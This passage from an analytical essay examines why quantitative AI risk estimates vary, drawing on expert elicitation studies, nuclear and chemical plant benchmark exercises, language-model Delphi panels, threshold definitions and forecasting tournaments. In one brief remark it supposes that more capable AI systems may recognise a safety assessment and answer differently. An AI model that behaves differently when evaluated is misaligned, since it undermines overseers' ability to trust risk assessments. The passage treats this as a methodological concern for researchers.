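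In principle, the number of steps a team uses shouldn't change the result. If the first team's figure for the damage per attack already allows for backups, a second team that adds backups as a separate step should raise that figure. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) make the same point about industrial plants in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. They say that different ways of dividing up a system should give similar results if analysts adapt the data consistently, but that in practice the choice may bias the answer. For example, an expert who puts the chance of getting into a network at 0.6 might say 0.7 for each half if the step is split in two. Multiplying those gives 0.49, and the expert may not notice the discrepancy.

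Teams also have to decide how the steps depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Suppose half the gangs use AI well and succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed at each step 30% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 0.6, so a team that multiplies the averages gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The true chance that a gang completes all three steps is (0.729 + 0.027) / 2 = 0.378, so the team's estimate is 43% too low. A team can avoid this mistake by asking for the chance of each step *given that* the gang has completed the earlier ones, since most of the gangs that reach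 the third step are skilled.

### The wording of the question

Wording can have much larger effects. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophic risks in 2022, the organisers surveyed the public about human extinction. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

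The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the tournament's results, one reader blamed the format, because people see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples and suggested swapping them, so that some people would see percentages next to rare events, such as death by lightning, and others odds next to common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

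An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that the effect was probably much smaller in the tournament. Most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand, the experts would be far less affected than the public, but their published figures would still mean very little.

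The employee's argument is also weaker for threat models than for extinction. Many AI experts had thought about human extinction before anyone surveyed them, but hardly any cybersecurity specialists have thought through how often a gang would get past a firm's antivirus software if it used an AI system that could solve one particular puzzle but nothing harder. Changes in a question's wording sway experts more when they have to form an opinion on the spot.

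Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem. In older surveys by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

### Two panels, one question

One small study comes close to testing whether AI risk estimates are repeatable. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal gang already inside a large company's systems would create working malware. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then estimated the chance again for each of five Cybench puzzles, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the gang's AI system could solve. The fastest human team had taken seven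 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

Seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question. The researchers split the experts into two parallel groups with the same material and procedure, and separated people from the same organisation so that the groups would be alike. They later excluded two of the seven, who had misunderstood the question.

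The groups disagreed most on the harder puzzles. For the fourth, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, these were the estimates of the five remaining experts:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to about 25. On the two previous puzzles, the gap narrowed slightly. Everyone in Group B settled on 33%, so someone who saw only that group would not have known that a similar group in another online room had settled near 58%. If this were one step in a chain like the toy model's, using Group A's answer instead of Group B's would make the final risk estimate about three quarters higher.

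Both groups had sensible reasons. Group A thought that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. A study of five people can't establish how much panels differ in general, and dividing the same five people differently might have closed the gap. But the study shows that experts can follow identical instructions and still interpret the evidence differently.

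Part of the problem was that the instructions were unclear. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the gang had, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering with slightly different assumptions. The later cyber models resolve the question of how reliably the system succeeds by specifying a success rate of more than nine times out of ten.

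Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. A second study that kept the same order would presumably reproduce this bias, making the two sets of results agree more closely than they should.

### When several teams analyse the same plant

Engineers have tested repeatability on a larger scale. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, began giving several teams the same system to analyse and comparing their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of these exercises, which covered system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error, and the sequences of events that lead to accidents. In the second, ten teams analysed the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany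 (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

The exercise on human error is the most relevant to AI because, like AI threat models, it relied heavily on judgements about what people will do. According to Poucet (1988), fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) describe how the coordinators gradually gave the teams less freedom. At first, each team analysed a set of routine tests at a German nuclear plant in its own way. The teams divided the work so differently that nobody could meaningfully compare their results.

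The coordinators then specified two errors, failing to notice a faulty valve and leaving vents open after the test, and told every team to use the same two methods. The estimates still varied widely. In the last phase, the coordinators did all the modelling and asked the teams only to quantify one precisely defined error. The spread narrowed but remained considerable, because teams took their values from different look-up tables within the same method, and often from different rows of the same table. Boring and colleagues conclude that, even without differences in modelling, the estimates in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

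The review also gives two reasons for caution. The exercise compared single best guesses, so some teams' uncertainty ranges may have overlapped. But some teams had used one method to calibrate the other, which made the two methods seem to agree more than they really did.

Lauridsen and colleagues report on a later exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed an ammonia storage plant. They visited the site, questioned the staff, and received the same documents and answers. Six of them then estimated how often various accidents would happen. When the coordinators saw how far the estimates differed, they specified several details, such as the length of pipe to consider and the number of deliveries per year, and asked the teams to recalculate. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after this change.

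| Accident | Own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 29 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the pipe, almost all the disagreement came from details that nobody had written down. On another pipeline, one team had considered ten metres of pipe and another a thousand. For the truck's unloading arm, the shared assumptions hardly helped, because one team had split the accident into four causes. It had failure data for only one of them and guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been about 40 times the lowest. The same could easily happen in a threat model, where modellers add steps for realism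 and then have no data for them.

Lauridsen and colleagues say that the differences fell to one or two orders of magnitude in every case except the truck's unloading arm. But by their own figures, the shared assumptions made the disagreement about the truck's tank worse, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

Some of the disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the same words differently. They had to estimate how far the gas would spread after a "catastrophic rupture" of the main refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the entire contents escaped at once, as if the tank had vanished. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof had failed. Phrases such as "full access to the AI system" or "a successful attack" are just as open to interpretation.

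The teams agreed much more on rankings. All six thought the truck's tank was the least likely to fail, and four of them put the ship's unloading arm first. This gives some support to Jackson and colleagues' view that agreement about order can be useful even when the numbers differ. But in one team's figures the most likely accident was about 25,000 times as frequent as the least likely, so teams could disagree widely about numbers without changing the order. AI misuse scenarios may be much closer together in frequency. The ranking also depended on the method. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would need instead of estimating frequencies, and it placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least.

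Differences of this size can change decisions. At the time, the Dutch rules for land near chemical plants allowed an existing plant to expose any individual to an annual risk of death of up to 1 in 100,000, and a new plant up to 1 in a million. If two teams' estimates of that risk differ by a factor of a hundred, whether a plant passes can easily depend on which team made the estimate.

Each team's own error range would not have shown the planners how much the teams' results differed. Lauridsen and colleagues note that in an early Ispra exercise on system reliability, individual teams' ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between teams. A range from one AI risk model may have the same weakness, since it covers the uncertainty of the experts who took part but not uncertainty about the modellers' choices.

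Analysts can do better on well-defined tasks. In a study that Boring and colleagues also review, Barry Kirwan asked thirty experienced analysts, ten using each of three methods, to estimate from descriptions how often thirty human errors occurred. About 72% of their estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded frequency. That is respectable for rare slips in routine maintenance, but for a step in a ransomware attack, an error of that size could mean estimating a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 50%.

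The ammonia figures don't transfer directly to AI. Estimates of an accident frequency can differ by a factor of a thousand, which is impossible for a probability that everyone places between 25% and 65%. But the number of attackers has no such limit, and the SaferAI experts disagreed most about quantities of that kind. The ammonia teams also had decades of records on pipes and tanks, a site they could visit and fairly settled physics for much of the problem. AI risk modellers have less of all this, so they have little reason to expect their results to be more repeatable than the ammonia teams'.

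### Panels of language models

Repeating an elicitation with human experts is slow and expensive, but language models make it cheap. In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz automate the whole process. They give a language model five personas, such as a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, and supply each with the question and the evidence. Each persona returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the answers without attributing them. The personas then revise their answers, and the program combines the final estimates. Anyone with the same prompts and model version can run the panel again, so the method has about as much procedural objectivity as an elicitation can have.

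Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy by hiding one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showing the panel the results of other systems, and asking it to estimate the missing figure. Panels that ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results would have missed by 12 to 20 points, so the panels were clearly using information about each system. But estimating a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than estimating how often real gangs succeed, and the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

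Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the malware questions from the study with two human groups. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1's differed from Group A's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have been more than 11 points from Group B's on average, so it agreed closely with only one group of experts, and nobody knows which group was right.

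Lorenz and Fritz found a more revealing problem when they repeated the SaferAI study of ransomware. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. The panellists were asked to estimate the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five on each model's panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Running the original panel again would probably have reproduced the low figure, which could have passed as a stable consensus if they had not compared it with human experts' estimates and examined the panellists' reasoning.

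The personas do little to prevent such shared mistakes. Before discussion, different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 points on the SaferAI questions, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After discussion, these figures were 0.5 and 4.4. The five personas on each model now gave almost the same answers, which depended mainly on which company's model was used. Lorenz and Fritz advise users to judge uncertainty by the first-round answers and the disagreement between language models, because the final spread on one panel is too narrow.

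Where the evidence is thin, the choice of language model matters more. In a third comparison, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2300, the medians from two panels, each using a different company's model, differed by a factor of 2.6. For 2050 under strong warming, both panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, but the human median was 120, so close agreement between models does not guarantee agreement with human specialists.

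AI risk estimates can be circular in a way that sea-level estimates can't. Jackson and colleagues worry that language models would be assessing the same kind of technology they come from. If language models generally overrate how much they can help criminals, panels of models from several companies may all repeat the error. More capable systems may also recognise that they are taking part in a safety assessment and answer differently. Because qualified humans are scarce, Jackson and colleagues call for stricter validation and ways to combine language models with human oversight, rather than for avoiding the models. This is already a practical concern because the SaferAI team relies heavily on simulated experts.

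### Measuring the difference between teams

A better protocol could have prevented much of the disagreement among the ammonia teams. An AI risk team can publish its rules for choosing scenarios and dividing them into steps, along with the exact questions and briefing material. If it uses simulated experts, it can also publish the prompts and the version of the language model. It should also state how well the victim is defended, how long the attackers have and what counts as success.

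However, a protocol that controls too much can lead teams to agree on a wrong number. The Ispra coordinators reduced the spread partly by doing the modelling themselves, and if a shared model is faulty, all fifteen teams can repeat its error. It would therefore be useful to repeat an AI risk estimate in two ways. A new panel could answer the original questions, which would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of experts. A separate team could build its own model of the same threat from scratch, which would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of steps.

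A team may be able to check how much its results vary between groups without recruiting more experts. Murray and colleagues note that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, so a team with nine experts already has a reason to split them into groups of four and five. Comparing the two groups' results would give only a rough idea of the spread, but the team couldn't estimate it at all from a single group.

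Each panel's results should appear side by side. If two panels estimate the damage in the toy model at $5.4 million and $18.9 million, reporting an average of about $12 million would hide the most important finding, that the answer depends heavily on whom the team asked. If both panels also concluded that better backups would prevent more damage than better spam filters, a government could act on that without knowing which total was more accurate.

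Framing tests need more people than a cybersecurity panel has. To find out why the public's extinction estimates differed so much, researchers would have to pair each answer format (percentages or odds) with each kind of example (common or rare), and give each of the four versions to a different random group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, is well suited to this test. Small panels can at least vary the order of their questions, so that not everyone sees the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and try out the wording on several language models first. The models' answers may be wrong, but this check would have revealed the confusion over the $550,000 ransom before any human expert saw the question.

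## Which value judgements are built into the estimates?

Two teams can follow the same protocol, get the same numbers and still disagree about whether a risk is serious, because seriousness depends partly on what they care about. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard definition of risk as the uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value". Analysts must therefore decide which outcomes are bad before they can estimate a risk in this sense. Less obviously, values also affect whether analysts decide they have enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

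### How much evidence is enough?

Anyone who draws a conclusion from uncertain evidence can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Demanding stronger evidence makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the evidence can't settle. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. People put up with smoke alarms that burnt toast sets off because missing a fire would be much worse.

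AI companies face this problem when they test whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase identifies a real concern but is too loosely defined to enforce consistently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own wording. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

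In an invented trial, an analyst gives 40 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the work, and lets half of them use the AI system. Nine of those 20 succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. If the system made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 16% of the time. Researchers conventionally require that figure to be no more than 5%, so by that standard the analyst has not found a statistically significant uplift. The convention favours one kind of mistake over the other, because it keeps false alarms rare even when, in a trial this small, that means many real effects go undetected.

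Suppose the analyst also considers other tests and puts the probability of meaningful uplift at 30%. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. If the probability of uplift is p, treating the model as dangerous has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and clearing it has an expected loss of p × M. The first is lower when p is greater than F / (F + M), so that fraction is the threshold for treating the model as dangerous.

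| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Bar | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $900 million | 10% | Treat as meaningful uplift |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% | Don't |
| $400 million | $100 million | 80% | Don't |

A false alarm costs the company money and hinders vaccine researchers whose questions the model now refuses to answer. The expected harm from a miss is an average over many possible futures, in most of which nobody attempts an attack. Analysts can agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions if they weigh these harms differently.

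Experts also have to decide how large an increase in the chance of success is "meaningful". An extra two percentage points might be trivial for phishing but alarming for a pandemic virus. The choice of baseline matters too, because a model may add a lot compared with the tools of 2021 but very little compared with last year's models.

Companies have sometimes acted on evidence well short of proof. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, and Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4. This is reasonable if missing a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic. Anthropic was less cautious about its upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In 2026 it acknowledged that, taken literally, "many models already" gave the "significant help" that the threshold describes.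 It thought this reading was too literal for the risks it had in mind, concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 did not meet the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, but it was deciding how much help matters, and the stricter reading would have placed a burden on Anthropic itself.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

Experts also need to know how bad an outcome must be before it counts. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, California's Senate Bill 53 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) set very different thresholds. The bill's text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. LEAP's latest forecasts on the subject are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

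| Source | Term | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| LEAP | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths | At least $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last column divides each financial threshold by the corresponding number of people. If each source meant its two thresholds to be equally bad, the value of a life implied by LEAP would be 20,000 times that implied by the Delphi study. Nobody intended these valuations, since the thresholds are cut-offs for sorting events, and the Delphi team warns that the anchors within a grade may not be equivalent. It suggests that "authoritarian lock-in", which its rubric also calls catastrophic, might be closer to 100 million deaths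 than to one million. Still, two experts who both give a 15% chance of catastrophic harm may be picturing different events, one a very expensive year of fraud and the other a million deaths.

The same event can also fall into different categories under different definitions. A cyberattack that an AI system carries out without supervision, destroying $50 billion of property but killing nobody, would be catastrophic under SB 53 but too small for LEAP. It would fall into a gap in the Delphi rubric, where "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses start at $100 billion. The team created this gap after a pilot, when it raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion because it had found that some risks already cause more than that in damage each year. It did not change the threshold for deaths. California's legislators also changed a threshold in SB 53. An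 analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft that set it at more than 100 people.

Whether experts consider an AI disaster likely depends heavily on how "disaster" is defined. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050, which the panel defines as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

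The Delphi team uses a second line, a 10% probability, to compare risks. It calls this a descriptive reference level, "not an objective threshold", and notes that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across it. The difference between a risk at 9% and one at 11% therefore means little.

### Which harms get a number?

SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The attacks in the toy ransomware model would not count, however much damage they did in total, because people direct them and each one costs only $1 million. The law also excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity. Legislators may have good reasons for these limits, but a company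 that finds a low "catastrophic risk" under the law has not shown that its model will do little harm.

Researchers make similar choices. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias outside their scope. The Delphi study has a much broader scope, but none of its ten areas of harm includes harm to AI systems or animals. When the team asked about the welfare of AI systems, it told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and many found this difficult. The team therefore warns against taking the low ratings as a judgement that this risk is unimportant.

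The unit of measurement can also hide a value judgement. If a model counts only dollars, a scam that takes $500 from each of 2,000 pensioners counts the same as one attack that costs a profitable firm $1 million. Anterola and colleagues measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars but harm from biological attacks in numbers of people. They could have converted one into the other using a standard dollar value for a life, but they prefer not to add a "contestable conversion parameter".

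They also count the harm that AI does through cyberattacks but not the harm it prevents. In their illustrative model, public access to a system at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a strong hacking model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. About 73% of this comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think AI also helps defenders most. If AI defences stopped three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Even if they stopped all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. The finding that the harm exceeds $1 billion a year would therefore hold either way, though it still depends on the team's other inputs, many of which are its own guesses.

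### Central or worst-case estimates

Suppose the $10.8 million of annual damage in the toy model averages two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that gangs use AI poorly and do $2 million of damage, and a 10% chance that they use it well and do $90 million. An analyst could honestly report $2 million as the most likely figure or $10.8 million as the expected one. A regulator who wants a figure that the damage has at most a 5% chance of exceeding would have to use $90 million.

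The best figure depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that safety thresholds may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can plan around the average, but a hospital cannot if one bad year would force it to close.

A worst-case estimate is as honest as a central one if the analyst labels it. Caution causes problems when analysts build it into the inputs. An expert might set the chance of success for each of three steps so high that the true value has only a 10% probability of exceeding it. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three true values are that high is 1 in 1,000, so the product would be far more pessimistic than anyone intended. One model can also contain assumptions that push its estimate in opposite directions, so readers can't tell from the total whether it is cautious. Anterola and colleagues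 assume that AI gives defenders no help, which raises their estimate, but they also tie the number of attacks to present levels, which would make it too low if AI systems began attacking on their own.

### Can analysts leave the values to others?

Defenders of value-free science would tell the analyst in the uplift trial to report only the 30%. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. An expert in laboratory work has no special authority on how much a society should spend to avoid an epidemic, and people with different values can all use the same probability.

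The political case for this division of labour is strong. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as the level of risk that a society or individual is willing to bear. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over decisions that belong to democratic processes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds the practical argument that fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to justify to itself whatever level it later finds. But the paper also warns that thresholds may reward artificially low estimates, because a company that can't change the threshold has more reason to lower its estimate of the probability. This is one reason the paper recommends that thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

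Douglas replies that researchers make value judgements long before anyone chooses a threshold. In the uplift trial, somebody had to decide who counted as a novice, whether a contaminated sample counted as a success, and when to stop testing. A miss is more likely if the analyst stops after one cheap test than after five expensive ones.

Regulators also make value judgements when they choose which tests to require. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss which tests the European Union may require of AI companies, since EU law forbids measures that are more burdensome than necessary. If two tests are about equally informative, the regulator should require the less burdensome one. But they write that when the evidence is unclear, deciding whether the remaining differences matter "requires a normative judgment". They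 suggest starting with simple tests and moving to more realistic ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide when the regulator is confident enough to stop testing.

Richard Rudner made a more general point in 1953, three years before Jeffrey's paper. A scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted that 30% is good enough, and that conclusion might also be wrong. A scientist who gives a range of 20% to 45% instead still has to decide how wide the range should be.

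The defenders of value-free science are right that the analyst can report an estimate of 30% and let a legislature choose between a threshold of 10% and one of 50%. For a few other important choices, the analyst can report the result both ways, for example by adding that the estimate would be 34% if the contaminated sample counted as a success. But nobody can do this for the hundreds of small decisions in a large risk model, so some value judgements will remain in the estimate. Douglas argues that hiding these judgements leaves them in place and stops other people from examining them.

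### Which uses of values damage an estimate?

Analysts still may not use their values in place of evidence. Douglas calls this requirement detached objectivity, and it is weaker than the value-free ideal, which forbids values altogether. Suppose an analyst thinks that failing to detect a dangerous model would be terrible. That is a good reason to recommend safeguards at a probability of 30%, but it is no reason to report 60%, because it isn't evidence that the model gives uplift. If the analyst reports 60% anyway and the regulator has set the bar at 50%, the regulator will impose safeguards that its own standard doesn't justify. A company employee who drops an inconvenient trial because they want the model released is also using values in place of evidence, as is a campaigner who cites only the alarming trials.

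Values can properly influence which questions people study. A team may investigate biological weapons because it fears them more than fraud. But if it picks only tests that it expects to show uplift, or only tests too easy or too hard to show any, its choice of tests partly determines the result.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an analyst has crossed this line, so analysts should disclose both their values and their interests. In the uplift case, a useful statement of values might read: "We treated a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Readers who consider them equally bad should not treat this result as meaningful uplift." The analyst could also state what counted as success, which harms were left out of the trial, and which borderline decisions changed the result. A reader with different values could then redo the last step without repeating the trial.

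Readers can use a statement of interests to look for places where wishes may have replaced evidence. Mougan and colleagues disclose that one of them has equity in Irregular, an AI security company, and their listed affiliations show that several work for the European AI Office, part of the body that enforces the rules they discuss. The Delphi team reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for its study and reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis. The team also says that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, and that keeping answers anonymous and aggregating them limits these panellists' influence. This protects the result from any one panellist, but readers who see only the averages can't check whether panellists with a stake in AI gave lower estimates than the others. The team could publish separate averages for the two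 groups without naming anyone.

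## Does argument among experts correct their estimates?

Disclosing panellists' interests shows readers where bias might enter, but someone still has to challenge the estimates, and the experts have to revise them when a challenge is sound. Longino's account of interactive objectivity requires both challenge and revision. The SaferAI experts had one online discussion between two rounds of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has given experts months to argue and offered them money for changing one another's minds.

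### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The XPT, the Institute's tournament on catastrophic risks, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, swaps these figures but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the superforecasters must have been the larger group.

Policy debates often assume that a risk is big enough to matter, without anyone giving a number. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author says that the team wanted to make people's starting points visible, and that the superforecasters and the experts might both be wrong.

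*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. The teams also summarised the main arguments for high and low forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for rationales that helped others forecast better.

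These are the groups' median estimates for AI. The figures in the first column come from the roughly 30 experts who specialised in AI.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to close these gaps, and neither side materially moved the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was true even of the most active participants. The two sides were much closer on how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

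The tournament formally did well on the first of Longino's conditions, since everyone had a recognised place to object, but that place did not work very well in practice. Several participants described their experience in comments on the Institute's announcement. One said that they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another, whose team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

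The membership was also narrower than one might expect from its size. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for AI risk. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

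### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. For questions that resolve after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were to what the others said. The Institute calls this "intersubjective" accuracy.

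Suppose a participant thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is 10%, but predicts medians of 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. She would get a nearly perfect score. Her own estimate isn't scored, so she has no reason to hide it, but she isn't rewarded for its accuracy either. The scoring gives her a reason to find out what her opponents believe, which is useful in a debate.

People with high reciprocal scores, meaning those who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting the distant future, readers should put more weight on the low estimates. Hadshar mentions some evidence that it carries over to short-range forecasts, but says nobody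 knows whether it carries over to long-range ones. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. And superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to one another a lot. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The first suspicion may also be true of AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

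In April and May 2023, the Institute tested these suspicions with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began their search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts in general disagree, and whether it shrank is of more interest.

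The participants argued on a forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

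| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. In the concerned group, six members lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, but at most two of the six changes look like products of the debate. Three of the six said they changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one gave no reason. Of the other two, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the other had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

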